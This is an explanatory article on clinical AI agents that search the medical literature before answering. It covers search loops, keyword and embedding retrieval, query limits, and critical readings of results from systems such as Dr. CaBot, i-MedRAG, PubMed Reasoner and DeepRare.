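# Clinical AI agents that search the medical literature before answering, and limits on how often they may search

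## What is an agent that searches the literature before it answers?

An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop in which it can call outside tools, read what they return and decide what to do next. In a clinical literature-search agent, one of those tools searches a database of medical papers. A doctor or researcher supplies a question or a description of a patient. The model sends a query, reads the abstracts that come back, sends another query, and eventually stops and writes an answer with references. In a short review, Ardic (2026) defines clinical AI agents more broadly as systems that plan toward a goal, use tools and adjust later actions to intermediate results, and notes that few have been evaluated prospectively in routine care.

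Builders usually set a query limit, or search budget, which caps the number of searches an agent can make. Dr. CaBot, the agent in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025), can make at most 25 queries per case.

### Why a model's memory is not enough

A language model learns from a large body of text and stores what it retains in numerical parameters. After training, these parameters stay fixed and the model can no longer consult the text. But medicine keeps changing. In 2011, a systematic review from Cochrane, an organization that pools the evidence on medical questions, concluded that larger trials were needed to judge whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. The 2019 update concluded that the antibiotics may prevent these infections, though the benefit may be small and resistance is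 a risk.

*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) collected 512 questions on which Cochrane's verdict had changed in this way. Eight models released between 2023 and early 2025 gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time. There were only three possible verdicts (supported, refuted, not enough information), so blind guessing would pick the outdated one about a third of the time, which makes that figure weaker evidence than it looks. The models' lower average scores on questions from recent years are stronger evidence. Older reviews also appeared more often than newer ones in the training text of OLMo 2, a fully open model.

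Clinical guidelines give a cleaner test. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions based on differences between successive versions of the same guideline. Each question offered the current recommendation, the superseded one, two wrong alternatives and "I don't know". OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the superseded one 15.1%. Accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines got newer, rather than dropping suddenly at the end date of a model's training data, probably because recent recommendations have had less time to spread through the text that models learn from. Training on data with a later end date would therefore help less than one might hope.

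Answers from memory are also hard to check, because the model has no record of where it learned something and may produce text that only looks like a reference when a user asks for one. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (2026), the chatbot made up 195 of 2,736 references, about 7%, and fewer than half of its citations were correct in every detail. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), GPT-5 reached expert level on a postgraduate orthopedic examination but fabricated or misrepresented a third of its references, for right answers as well as wrong ones. The two rates are not comparable, since the second also counts real papers that the model described wrongly, but either is high enough that a reader would have to look up every reference.

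Giving the model the relevant text is the obvious remedy for both problems. In *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* (2025), physicians compared GPT-4's advice on five hepatitis B cases with World Health Organization guidelines published days before. Agreement was 91% when the model was given the guidelines and 51% when it answered without them. But the researchers had already picked the right document, which an agent would have to find among millions. Results are mixed on whether retrieval still improves answers when the model has to do that search.

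### From a tool call to a search loop

A language model produces only text. A tool call is text in a predefined format that the surrounding program recognizes and acts on. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) includes a simple example. Its prompt instructs a model to request a laboratory test by writing the test's name between a pair of "test" tags, and to write its final answer between "diagnosis" tags. If the model writes "CBC" (complete blood count) between the test tags, the program looks up the result and adds it to the conversation, and the model continues from there.

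With a literature tool, the model writes a search, and the program runs it against the database and adds the returned text to the conversation. A query is one call to the tool, and a passage is one piece of returned text, often an abstract.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means giving a model retrieved passages along with the question. In its simplest form, single-round retrieval, the program searches once, usually with the question itself as the query, and the model answers from the results. In iterative retrieval, later queries depend on what earlier ones returned. Suppose a patient has unexplained high blood calcium. A first search on causes of high calcium might return papers on overactive parathyroid glands, several cancers and sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs. The program can then use the term "sarcoidosis", which came from those results and not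 from the case, to search for how the disease presents when the chest X-ray looks normal.

Searching in several rounds also lets the system fix a bad search. The agent in *PubMed Reasoner* (Zhang, Liu and Murai, 2026) reads the titles and abstracts from its first query, revises the search terms and searches again before it starts to extract evidence. In single-round retrieval, the model can't correct a badly worded query, so it has to answer from irrelevant papers or ignore them.

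Stripped of the details that differ between systems, the loop for a diagnostic case looks like this:

```
read the case; list candidate diagnoses; queries_used = 0
while queries_used < query_limit:
    write a query from the case, the candidates and the passages so far
    receive passages from the literature tool; queries_used += 1
    update the candidate diagnoses
    if the evidence seems sufficient: stop searching
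write the answer, with citations to the passages
```

An agent can stop before it reaches the limit, so one allowed 25 queries may stop after four. With a limit of zero, the loop never runs and the same model answers the same case from memory, which is the no-search baseline. With a limit of one, the agent does single-round retrieval. The list of candidates is a separate object here, but in many real systems it is part of the model's running notes.

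### Keyword search and embedding search

What the agent can find depends heavily on the kind of search its tool uses. The U.S. National Library of Medicine runs PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers, which indexes more than 35 million references and searches them by matching words. Because medicine has many names for the same thing, the library maintains a controlled vocabulary, the Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), and attaches headings from it to articles. Librarians at the University of Missouri–St. Louis compare MeSH to the index of a book and say an article usually has 10 to 15 headings. PubMed also translates everyday terms into headings where it can. In an example from Ohio State University's *What is Automatic Term Mapping (ATM)?*, "heart attack" leads to the heading Myocardial Infarction.

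Searchers combine terms with the Boolean operators AND, OR and NOT. AND narrows a search to records that satisfy both conditions, OR widens it to records that satisfy either, and NOT excludes. Take the question of whether sarcoidosis can cause high blood calcium. As a PubMed query it might read:

```
Sarcoidosis[mesh] AND (Hypercalcemia[mesh] OR "high calcium")
```

The tag in square brackets makes PubMed look for the subject heading. Quotation marks make it search for an exact phrase, which it does not translate into MeSH headings. UMSL warns that a search for "postpartum depression" in quotation marks misses papers that use the term "postnatal depression".

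Embedding search avoids exact wording altogether. A separate model converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The same idea applies to single words: in the illustration from *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* (2026), "dog" lies close to "puppy" and further from "dinosaur". For this kind of search the query can be an ordinary phrase:

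```
sarcoidosis as a cause of high blood calcium
```

The tool converts the phrase into a vector *q*, compares it with the stored vector *p* of every abstract, or with a promising subset to save time, and returns the nearest ones. Dr. CaBot's tool uses the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance:

*d*(*q*, *p*) = √[(*q*₁ − *p*₁)² + (*q*₂ − *p*₂)² + … ]

If each text were represented by only two numbers, a query at (1, 2) would be 1 away from an abstract at (2, 2) and 5 away from one at (4, 6), so the first abstract would rank higher. An abstract about "elevated serum calcium in granulomatous disease" may well be close to the query though they share almost no words.

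The two methods also fail differently, which matters because the agent has to react to its search results. A Boolean query that is too strict returns nothing, so the agent can at least see that it should loosen the query. Embedding search always returns the nearest passages, even when nothing in the database is relevant, and the model has to notice that they don't help. Because it ranks passages by distance, it also has no real equivalent of NOT. However, the model must know the headings and get the syntax right to write a Boolean query, whereas an embedding query can be a plain description of the patient.

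### Scoring a list of diagnoses

For a hard case the useful answer is rarely a single name. Physicians write a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain the findings, and most agents in this field do the same. The standard score is top-k accuracy: the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first *k* on the list. Some papers call it Recall@k or Hit@k. Imagine an agent that produces ten diagnoses for each of three patients:

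| Patient | Correct diagnosis | Place on the agent's list |
|---|---|---|
| A | Sarcoidosis | 1st |
| B | Infective endocarditis | 4th |
| C | Addison's disease | Not on the list |

Only patient A counts toward top-1 accuracy, which is one in three, or 33%. Top-5 accuracy is two in three, or 67%, because patient B also counts. The third patient doesn't count at any value of *k* because the agent never listed the correct diagnosis, so top-10 accuracy is also 67%. The score can only stay level or rise as *k* grows, so comparing one system's top-10 accuracy with another's top-1 accuracy is not very informative.

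The score also depends on what counts as a match, since a looser rule raises it without any change in the agent. Buckley and colleagues use a second language model to judge matches. *STAGE-Med* (Li, Pu and colleagues, 2026) converts each of five listed diagnoses to an International Classification of Diseases code and accepts it if the first three characters agree with the hospital's principal diagnosis. It then averages that result with a looser match on two characters.

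### What a query limit counts, and what it does not

A query limit caps how many times the agent may call the literature tool on one case, but how much the agent reads also depends on how many articles each query returns. Dr. CaBot receives five articles per query, so 25 queries return at most 125 abstracts, some of which may be repeats. With ten articles per query, the same limit would allow 250.

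A limit on queries also differs from a limit on turns, where a turn is one pass of the loop. Each turn in the pseudocode above contains exactly one query, but some agents can send several queries at once or spend a turn only on reasoning. Ten turns with three queries each make 30 queries, which would break a limit of 25 queries but stay within a limit of 20 turns.

A token limit caps how much text the model can read and write. Tokens are fragments of text, often shorter than a word, and their number largely determines what a run costs. At roughly 300 tokens per abstract, 125 abstracts come to about 37,500 tokens before the model has written anything, so an agent can run out of tokens before it runs out of queries. PubMed Reasoner combines a stopping rule for the rounds of query revision, a maximum number of articles to screen, and a token budget for reading them. If a report on such a system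 mentions only "the budget", readers can't tell which control ended the search.

The word "budget" causes more serious confusion in work on agents that examine a patient. The best-known of these agents is Microsoft's MAI-DxO, in which one language model simulates a panel of five doctors. Nori and colleagues tested it on 304 difficult published cases. The system starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then question the patient, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. It cannot search the literature. Its budget is in dollars, and it is charged a fixed $300 per visit plus the list price of each test. With OpenAI's o3 as the underlying model, MAI-DxO reached 81.9% accuracy at an average of $4,735 per case with no cap on spending, and one version with a budget reached 79.9% at about $2,400. The study appeared in *Science* in October 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft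 develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians who could use textbooks and the internet. The earlier preprint reported that it was four times as accurate as physicians who were not allowed to look anything up.

In STAGE-Med, several agents work on a hospital case, and each is limited to six steps. A step is one question about the patient's history or one request for an examination. Li and colleagues gave some of the rival systems 24 steps to test whether more steps would help. For a team of three unrestricted agents, the fourfold increase raised overall top-5 accuracy from 35.5% to 38.0% and multiplied the tokens used per case by 4.4.

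Such numbers are not good evidence about literature searching, because limits on questions and tests restrict something different from limits on literature queries. A question or a test yields a new fact about this patient, and an agent that runs out may never learn the one finding that settles the diagnosis. A literature query yields general knowledge about diseases, some of which the model already holds in memory. Nori and colleagues put the computing cost of MAI-DxO at about $0.15 per case, against thousands of dollars for the tests, which also take patients' time and cause discomfort. A cap on literature queries doesn't directly spare the patient any of this, so the reasons for one have to be computing cost, waiting time, and the effect of additional passages on the answer.

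## How does one such agent turn a case into a differential diagnosis?

Since 1923, the *New England Journal of Medicine* has published clinicopathological conferences (CPCs) from Massachusetts General Hospital. In each one, the patient's doctors present a difficult real case, an expert who had no part in it reasons step by step toward a diagnosis, and the doctors then reveal the answer. In Caruso's Harvard Medical School article *An AI System With Detailed Diagnostic Reasoning Makes Its Case*, Arjun Manrai, one of Dr. CaBot's creators, describes the cases as "filled with distractions and red herrings".

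Researchers have tested diagnostic software on such cases for decades, mostly by checking whether the right disease was the program's final answer or on its list. Buckley and colleagues designed Dr. CaBot to imitate the expert's whole performance, including the argument for and against each candidate, the references and the talk. It uses a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI, o3 in most of the tests and the newer GPT-5.4 in one. The paper describes a ready-made model that looks up old cases when a new one comes in, whereas NEJM Clinician, a companion publication of the journal, describes the system as trained on all the published case records. Besides what it learned in training, the model can draw on two old cases and a library of abstracts for medical knowledge.

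### The library

To build the library, the team copied OpenAlex, an index of published research that draws on PubMed and other sources, and kept only clinical journals with an impact factor of at least 10. A journal's impact factor is roughly how many citations its average paper from the previous two years receives in a year. This left 204 journals with 3,474,245 papers. The agent can search abstracts for 1,623,047 of them (47%), presumably because OpenAlex has no abstract for the rest, many of which will be letters, editorials and older articles. The agent searches by embedding rather than by keyword.

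An impact factor cutoff of 10 keeps the big general journals and the leading specialty journals but drops most others, which leaves the library with less than a twentieth as many records as PubMed. It probably affects reports on single patients most. Other papers rarely cite these reports, so journals that publish many of them tend to have low impact factors. For a very rare disease, a handful of such reports may be all that exists. Restricting the library to clinical journals may also exclude some of the genetics and laboratory journals where scientists first link a gene to a disease.

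Some material is missing whatever the cutoff. The library covers only journals, so it lacks guidelines that a health agency publishes only on its own website. Abstracts also leave out most of each paper. A study of sarcoidosis might mention high blood calcium in the abstract but report only in a table how many of those patients had a normal chest X-ray. Because the library is a copy, the agent can't find newer papers until someone updates it. The agent gets no warning of these gaps, since a query about a disease that the 204 journals have never covered still returns five abstracts.

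A narrow library also has advantages. Its abstracts are more likely to come from large, carefully reviewed studies, and physicians will know the journals. A smaller collection also has fewer similar but less relevant papers that could displace the right one from the top five. The paper's main text doesn't compare this library with a broader one, so it's hard to say whether these advantages outweigh the loss of breadth for diagnosis. They probably do for common diseases, but I expect the loss of case reports to make the agent worse at diagnosing the rare diseases that fill case conferences.

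### From the case to the written discussion

A user supplies the case presentation and any images. The program converts the presentation into a vector, compares it with more than 6,000 earlier cases and gives the model two similar ones as examples of expert reasoning. An earlier version of the paper describes letting users choose the decade these examples came from and prompting the model to mimic the style of the expert's discussion.

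This lookup happens once, before the search loop starts, and doesn't count toward the 25 queries. It is meant to show the model how an expert reasons and writes, but it also provides medical information. For example, one of the paper's sample cases is a 70-year-old man with fluid that keeps collecting around his left lung. An expert's discussion of a similar patient would probably cover many of the same causes, so the model may have part of its list of possible diagnoses before its first search.

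The model then searches the library. For the man with the recurrent fluid, it might search early on for causes of fluid on one side when the laboratory finds no cancer cells in it. Later, it might look into one candidate, such as a leak from the duct that carries lymph through the chest.

Even the full 125 results would equal only about one in every 13,000 abstracts in the library, and some are likely to be repeats, because queries about the same patient are similar and will often return the same abstracts. If every query after the first returned two abstracts the model had already seen, 25 queries would yield 77 different ones.

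The library holds only text, so the model must put an X-ray finding into words before searching for it, and this step is a weak point. CaBot answered 79% of image questions correctly in dermatology but only 58% in cardiology, and its radiology scores ranged from 58% to 67%. A model that misreads a scan will search for the wrong disease, and the abstracts it finds may make the mistake look well supported.

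After the search, the model writes a discussion that cites the literature. CaBot then uses o3 to turn the text into slides and a script for a narrated video of about five minutes, with "um" and "uh" included in the narration. Users can ask follow-up questions, but CaBot answers these in a fast mode with its tools switched off, so it cannot search the literature. Readers who trust the first answer because of its references therefore have less reason to trust the later ones.

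According to Caruso, the literature search helps CaBot cite its work properly and avoid made-up facts. The test results support this more modest claim better than they support the claim that searching improves diagnosis.

### What the blinded doctors judged

Buckley and colleagues gave five internal medicine physicians pairs of discussions from 31 cases. CaBot had written one discussion in each pair, and the journal's original expert had written the other. The physicians had to say which was which, and they identified the source correctly in 16 of 62 trials, or 26% (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). The team counted one "unsure" response as a wrong answer.

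Random guessing would have scored about 50%. The physicians scored lower because they mostly mistook CaBot's text for the expert's and vice versa. One physician found "human speech patterns" in CaBot's text and "AI speech patterns" in the expert's. Another comment called an expert's discussion "crazy verbose" and expressed shock that a physician might have written it. The two judgments within a pair are hardly independent, so the effective sample size is closer to 31 than to 62, but a score this low would still be unlikely by chance. CaBot receives old discussions as models of style, which probably explains some of the confusion.

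The physicians also rated 44 of the texts, from 22 cases, without knowing who had written them. CaBot scored higher than the experts on all four scales: overall quality, justification of each diagnosis, quality and accuracy of the citations, and how well the text engaged a learner. The citation scale comes closest to testing the search, but it reflects the physicians' impressions. Counting how many references support the sentences that cite them would have been more informative.

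In October 2025, the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed two discussions of the case of a 36-year-old man with sepsis, one by CaBot and one by Gurpreet Dhaliwal, a well-known diagnostician at the University of California, San Francisco. NEJM Clinician notes that neither had access to the other's reasoning and that the editors printed CaBot's text verbatim, including any errors. Caruso reports that the two reached comparable final diagnoses by different routes. However, this was one case, and a convincing discussion can still reach the wrong diagnosis. The editors warned that CaBot's discussion "has not been analyzed for correctness". CaBot's makers present it as a teaching tool and say it would need further improvement, validation and privacy protections before hospitals could consider using it.

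### Patients without a diagnosis

The case conferences are teaching material, edited so that a good reasoner can solve them. In a harder test, Buckley and colleagues gave CaBot, now running on GPT-5.4, health care providers' referral letters for 72 patients of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network. The network is a research study of the U.S. National Institutes of Health for people whose illness remains unexplained after extensive evaluation.

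The network's evaluation eventually led to a diagnosis for 26 of the patients. The other 46 had only a suggested diagnosis, based on a review of all the available records. Matching a suggested diagnosis means only that CaBot agreed with the network's doctors, who may be wrong.

| Cases | Correct category on the list | Specific disease or gene on the list | Correct top pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 72 | 50 (69.4%) | 46 (63.9%) | 35 (48.6%) |
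| 26 with a diagnosis from the network's evaluation | 16 (61.5%) | 13 (50.0%) | 14 (53.8%) |
| 46 with a suggested diagnosis | 34 (73.9%) | 33 (71.7%) | 21 (45.7%) |
| 26 whose letters did not mention the diagnosis | 10 (38.5%) | 8 (30.8%) | 6 (23.1%) |

The overall figure for CaBot's first choices seems to mix two standards. In the 46 cases with a suggested diagnosis, the first choice had to match the specific disease or gene. In the 26 with a diagnosis from the evaluation, the 14 successes include two in which only the broad category was right. Under the stricter standard, the total would be 33 of 72, or 45.8%.

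The last row of the table matters more because some letters already mentioned the diagnosis, perhaps as one suspicion among several, and a model can score well on those by picking it out. In the 26 cases whose letters did not mention it, CaBot's rate of listing the correct category fell to 38.5%, and its top pick was correct in only 23.1%. If these cases are among the 72, as the paper's wording suggests, CaBot listed the correct category for 87% of the remaining letters.

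Picking the right suspicion out of a long letter is still useful to a doctor, but the lower figures better indicate whether CaBot can suggest something the referring doctor left out. They are imprecise, since a standard 95% interval for 6 out of 26 runs from about 11% to 42%. Even so, CaBot named the specific disease or gene for eight of these patients from a letter alone, which is a good result given how much evaluation they had already had.

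An earlier study also tested language models on patients from the network. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *AI tools could shorten 'diagnostic odyssey' for patients with rare diseases* (2025) reports that the models reached diagnostic rates of 13.3% and 10.0%, compared with 5.6% for past clinical review. CaBot's rates are far higher, but it ran on a later model, and the two studies may have chosen patients and counted successes differently. The published results don't include GPT-5.4's score on the same letters without the tools, which is needed to determine what the literature search contributed.

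### CaBot against the model inside it

Such a comparison exists for the case conferences, at least for the system as a whole. The team built CPC-Bench, a benchmark of 47,648 questions from 7,102 conferences and the journal's image quizzes. Its ten tasks include writing a differential diagnosis from the initial presentation, proposing the next test, answering multiple-choice questions about the patient, and interpreting images. Ten physicians annotated cases to help build it.

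On the text-only tasks, CaBot answered 81% of questions correctly (79% to 82%), compared with 76% (75% to 78%) for o3 on its own. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored 76%, and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet scored 71%. On the tasks with images, CaBot scored 68% and o3 scored 67%.

CaBot's five-point lead over plain o3 on text is unlikely to be chance, but it reflects the combined effect of CaBot's instructions, old cases and literature tool. One of the text tasks is also finding the source of a clinical claim, where a literature tool has an obvious advantage.

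### Finding the paper behind a claim

In this task, the model receives a passage from a case conference with one reference removed. The passage might contain the claim that a certain rise in the hormone gastrin after an injection of secretin is diagnostic of a gastrinoma, a hormone-producing tumor. The model also receives the date the claim appeared. It then lists ten papers, and the answer counts as correct if the list includes the paper the expert cited.

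For this test, the team lowered CaBot's limit to 5 queries. On 659 claims published after 2000, CaBot listed the right paper 54% of the time (50% to 58%), compared with 27% (24% to 31%) for o3 without retrieval. CaBot found about 180 more sources than o3, using at most 25 search results per claim. This is the clearest evidence among CaBot's results that searching helps, because the test requires finding a particular paper and the tool is designed to find papers.

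The size of the gain depends on the setting, though. The library contains every journal that the correct answers came from, but it won't always contain the answer to a doctor's question. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 44%, apparently from memory, so part of the gap reflects how poorly o3 remembers references. Accuracy also declined for papers published after 2020, which are among those a model is least likely to know. On the other hand, if CaBot finds a different paper that supports the claim equally well, the answer counts as wrong, so 54% probably understates how often it finds a usable source.

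### How much of the diagnosis comes from searching

The citation task may account for much of CaBot's five-point lead on the text tasks. In an earlier version of the paper, the team calculated overall scores by pooling the questions from all tasks, so larger tasks counted for more. If the current version does the same, the citation questions would need to make up a little under a fifth of the pool for their 27-point gain to produce the entire lead. They probably make up between a tenth and a quarter, since there are 659 of them, alongside 1,869 multiple-choice questions, 377 differential-diagnosis cases and several other tasks. The lead may therefore include some improvement in diagnosis, or none. A separate score for CaBot on the differential-diagnosis task would show which, but the results section gives only the pooled figure.

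Searching had little room to improve the results. In the earlier version, o3 without a literature tool included the correct diagnosis in its list of ten in 84% of the conferences, up from 44% for the much older GPT-3.5. That 40-point gain came from better models without any searching, and CaBot inherits it from whatever model it runs on. On conferences from the 2000s and 2010s, o3 was right 87% of the time and the expert discussants 86%. Some of these cases may have been in the models' training data, although the team found similar performance on newer ones.

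Facts about the patient also make a large difference to accuracy. The team split each case into a series of events, such as a period at home or an admission, and revealed them to o3 in order. Its accuracy rose by 28 percentage points between the first event and the fifth. CaBot normally receives the full presentation at the start, with the relevant findings already gathered, so the case may be nearly solvable before it searches the literature.

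CaBot was allowed 25 queries for writing about a patient and 5 for tracing a reference, but these limits can't be meaningfully compared because the tasks and their scores differ. The paper's main text doesn't compare the 25-query limit with any other limit on the same cases, or report how many queries CaBot actually made. If CaBot usually stops after eight, lowering the limit to 15 would change almost nothing. If it usually uses all 25, the limit is ending searches that it would have continued, and a different limit could lead to a different diagnosis.

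## How do agents decide what to search for next?

The program around the model and the prompts its builders write, not the query limit, determine what an agent searches for and whether it stops before reaching that limit. Three published medical systems take different approaches. i-MedRAG asks a fixed number of questions, round by round. PubMed Reasoner revises its query until the results look right and only then starts reading. DeepRare proposes candidate rare-disease diagnoses and searches for evidence on each. All three use ready-made models that follow written instructions, but a model can also be trained to decide when to search and what to search for.

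### Fixed rounds of questions

*Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine with Iterative Follow-up Questions* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents i-MedRAG, which was designed for exam questions that take several steps. For instance, a system may have to work out the diagnosis before it can recommend a treatment, and a single search on the whole question often finds neither. i-MedRAG has the model break the question into smaller ones. The user sets the number of rounds (*m*), queries per round (*n*) and passages per query (*N*) in advance.

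```
history = empty
repeat m times:
    write n queries from the exam question and the history
    for each query:
        retrieve N passages
        answer the query from those passages
        add the query and its answer to the history
answer the exam question from the history
```

The model writes all the queries in a round from the same history, so it can't base one on the results of another. With four rounds of one query each, it can search in four successive steps, using earlier results to choose each new query, while a single round of four queries lets it search four topics at once. Both count as four queries toward a query limit.

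The program keeps only the queries and their answers in the history. It drops the passages because the models of the time could read only a limited amount of text at once. As a result, the model can't check an earlier answer against its source. If it misreads a passage in the first round, the mistake stays in the history until the end.

In one of the paper's examples, a 67-year-old man with bladder cancer develops ringing in his ears and hearing loss a week after his first chemotherapy. The question is how the unnamed drug that damaged his hearing acts against the cancer. Without retrieval, GPT-3.5 chose "generation of free radicals", which may help explain the ear damage but not the drug's main effect on the tumor. With a single round of retrieval, the passages didn't identify the drug, and the model replied that it could not determine the answer.

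i-MedRAG needed four queries. The model first asked how the chemotherapy drug for this cancer works, and the passages didn't say. It then asked about the side effects of such drugs. The answer listed problems such as painful urination and contact dermatitis but not hearing loss, and it seems to have mixed in treatments that doctors put directly into the bladder. For its third query, the model combined the cancer with the patient's symptom and asked which drug for it can cause this type of hearing loss. That produced the name cisplatin. The fourth query asked how cisplatin works, and the answer was that it binds to DNA and forms cross-links, which was the correct option.

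The last query depended on a name that appeared only in the third answer. The second query added little, though it may have directed the model toward side effects. With a limit of three queries, the model would have found the right drug but not its mechanism, although a stronger model could have supplied the mechanism from memory.

i-MedRAG has no way to stop early or ask for another round. In another example, the model had to choose the next test for a woman with fever and pain in the lower left abdomen. In its second round it asked what diverticulitis, an inflammation of pouches in the bowel wall, looks like on a CT scan, which helped it choose the scan. It also asked when diverticulitis requires surgery, which had no bearing on the question, but the settings required two queries per round.

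On MedQA, a set of questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, i-MedRAG raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 66.61% with single-round retrieval to 69.68%, a record for that model in 2024. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gained about seven percentage points. Both models gained less than half a point on a set of mostly simpler medical questions, probably because one search finds the information needed to answer them.

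These gains are mainly of historical interest. Xiong and colleagues noted that the newer GPT-4's error rate on MedQA was already close to the rate of mistakes in the answer key, which leaves little for repeated searching to fix. The design still has practical problems, because cost grows in proportion to the number of queries and the best *m* and *n* differ between models and types of question. The team chose these values using 100 practice questions, but a hospital with a new type of question would have to repeat that work. The team suggested that a model could instead decide how many queries each round needs.

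### Repairing the query before reading

In the cisplatin case, the model recovered from a poor query by switching to a different question. PubMed Reasoner, which Zhang and colleagues presented at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, tries to fix the query instead. This suits PubMed's keyword search, where one badly chosen heading can fill the results with irrelevant papers or exclude useful ones.

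The model first proposes MeSH headings with a reason for each, selects some and joins them with AND and OR. It runs the query and reads only the titles and abstracts that come back. It then checks every heading in three ways:

- **Coverage:** whether the concept appears in the returned records.
- **Alignment:** whether the articles that the heading brings in bear on the user's question.
- **Redundancy:** whether the heading overlaps with another one in the query.

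The paper illustrates this with the question of whether children with sleep deprivation are at higher risk of obesity. The first query is:

```
Sleep AND Obesity AND Children
```

The check finds "Sleep" too loosely related to the question and "Obesity" too narrow, and the model rewrites the query:

```
(Child OR Adolescent) AND Sleep Deprivation AND (Obesity OR Overweight)
```

Fixed rules then correct misplaced operators and brackets, so PubMed always receives a valid query. The model also keeps a list of its earlier queries. In the pseudocode Zhang and colleagues give in a longer version of the paper, revision ends when the results stop improving or the program reaches a maximum number of rounds.

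Because the model judges a query by the results it returns, this kind of check makes irrelevant papers easier to notice than missing ones. To widen a search, the model has to think of a synonym itself or find one in the abstracts. It seems to do this fairly well. GPT-4o's final queries contained 85% of the headings in the reference set, compared with 71% when it wrote a query without the checks. Almost none of its headings were wrong in either case.

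Reading begins only after the query is final. The model discards papers whose titles and abstracts look irrelevant, then reads up to 20 papers in batches of five. It extracts a passage from each paper and keeps the passage if it directly addresses the question. After each batch, the model judges whether the evidence covers the main parts of the question, and stops if it does. The program also ends the reading when the token budget runs out.

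Zhang and colleagues tested PubMed Reasoner on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions with short answers such as yes or no. With GPT-4o, it answered 78.3% correctly, about the same as human experts (78.0%). GPT-4o alone scored 75.2%, and a version that searched once scored 73.3%. The single-search version processed about 890 tokens per question and GPT-4o alone about 540, so the search can have added little more than one abstract. PubMed Reasoner processed about 53,000. Its five-point lead over the single-search version may therefore be due as much to the amount of text it read as to the quality of the query.

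A better test of the query checks is to remove them and leave the rest of the system in place. The team did this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Version | Accuracy on PubMedQA |
|---|---|
| Gemini alone, no search | 75.64% |
| Full PubMed Reasoner | 77.26% |
| Without the query checks | 75.60% |
| Without the filter on extracted passages | 77.24% |
| Abstracts in place of batch reading | 67.20% |
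| Summaries of papers in place of batch reading | 64.12% |

Without the query checks, the system was no more accurate than Gemini alone, so the query checks account for essentially all of the small accuracy gain from searching. They had a larger effect on citations. With query checks, 82.6% of answers cited at least one finding that had passed the system's own checks, compared with 64.5% without query checks.

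The last two rows are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues present them as support for reading in batches and stopping early, but both variants also replaced fuller text with something shorter, and both did much worse than Gemini without any search. To test whether stopping early helps, the team would have had to compare it with reading all 20 papers in the same detail. The abstract-only result may not apply to Dr. CaBot, whose library contains only abstracts, because CaBot does a different task and can search again after reading.

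PubMed Reasoner made an average of 2.49 searches per PubMedQA question, compared with 3.52 for a rival that drafts an answer first and then reconsiders it. It also used less than half as many input tokens. Its 53,000 tokens per question were still almost a hundred times what GPT-4o used on its own, and more than the roughly 37,500 that 25 of Dr. CaBot's queries might return. On a set of clinical knowledge questions, its input rose to about 99,000 tokens per question, and it scored 2.6 points higher than GPT-4o alone. A limit on queries would do little to control token use in a system that searches two or three times and then reads at length.

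The main weakness of the design is that the system can't return to its query once it has moved on to reading, a limit Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The model could add "cisplatin" to the search if the name appeared in an abstract during query revision, but if the name first appeared in the third paper it read, it could not search for how cisplatin works. The system may also miss relevant papers that PubMed ranks low, which matters most for unusual topics.

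### Proposing diagnoses and testing them

For a patient with an unexplained illness, the possible diagnoses are good search terms. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) built DeepRare around this idea and described it in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*, which *Nature* published in February 2026. The system accepts a written description of the patient, genetic test results or both. By default, it runs on the open model DeepSeek-V3.

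DeepRare first converts the description into terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard vocabulary for abnormal findings such as "microcephaly" (a small head). It uses these terms to search the web, PubMed and databases of rare diseases, and by default takes the top five pages from each source it uses. A smaller model summarizes the pages and discards any that aren't medical. DeepRare also looks for similar patients in a bank of 67,795 earlier cases and runs two existing diagnostic programs. The results go into a shared memory, and the main model uses them to propose diagnoses.

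DeepRare then searches for each proposed disease by its standard name. The model uses the new material to assess the candidates one at a time. The prompt requires it to label each diagnosis correct or incorrect, explain why and list the evidence. If the model labels at least one candidate correct, DeepRare writes its final answer with references. If the model rejects them all, the system starts again and takes more pages from each source.

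With five candidate diagnoses, one pass involves about six searches, one on the patient's findings and one on each disease. Each search may query several sources, but if it counts as one, a limit of 25 would allow four passes. The published algorithm has no such limit. It repeats until a diagnosis survives, and it has no way to conclude that nothing fits. The running system may well have a time limit, but the algorithm needs a limit too, because a patient with an undescribed disease could keep it repeating indefinitely.

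When DeepRare starts again, it keeps the patient's terms the same, so it mostly reads further down the same lists of results rather than rewriting the query. If the conversion to HPO terms lost an important detail, reading more results may not help. New searches can come only from new candidate diagnoses.

The stopping rule also risks premature closure, in which a diagnostician settles on an answer before examining the alternatives. DeepRare's second round of searching tests the diagnoses the model has already proposed, and the system looks for others only if all of these fail. A single plausible but wrong diagnosis is therefore enough to end the loop, even if the right disease was never on the list.

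Three specialists reviewed 200 cases in which the correct disease was missing from DeepRare's top five. In 41%, the model gave too much weight to some findings and too little to others. In another 38.5%, it picked a disease that closely resembles the right one. For example, it often confused a disorder of the *CTCF* gene with Cornelia de Lange syndrome, which can cause very similar facial features and similar developmental delays. Only 2.5% of the failures came from misuse of the retrieved evidence. More searching would rarely help with the look-alikes, because telling them apart requires a fact about the patient, such as the urine test result that was missing in the case of a newborn with high blood ammonia.

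### What DeepRare's results can support

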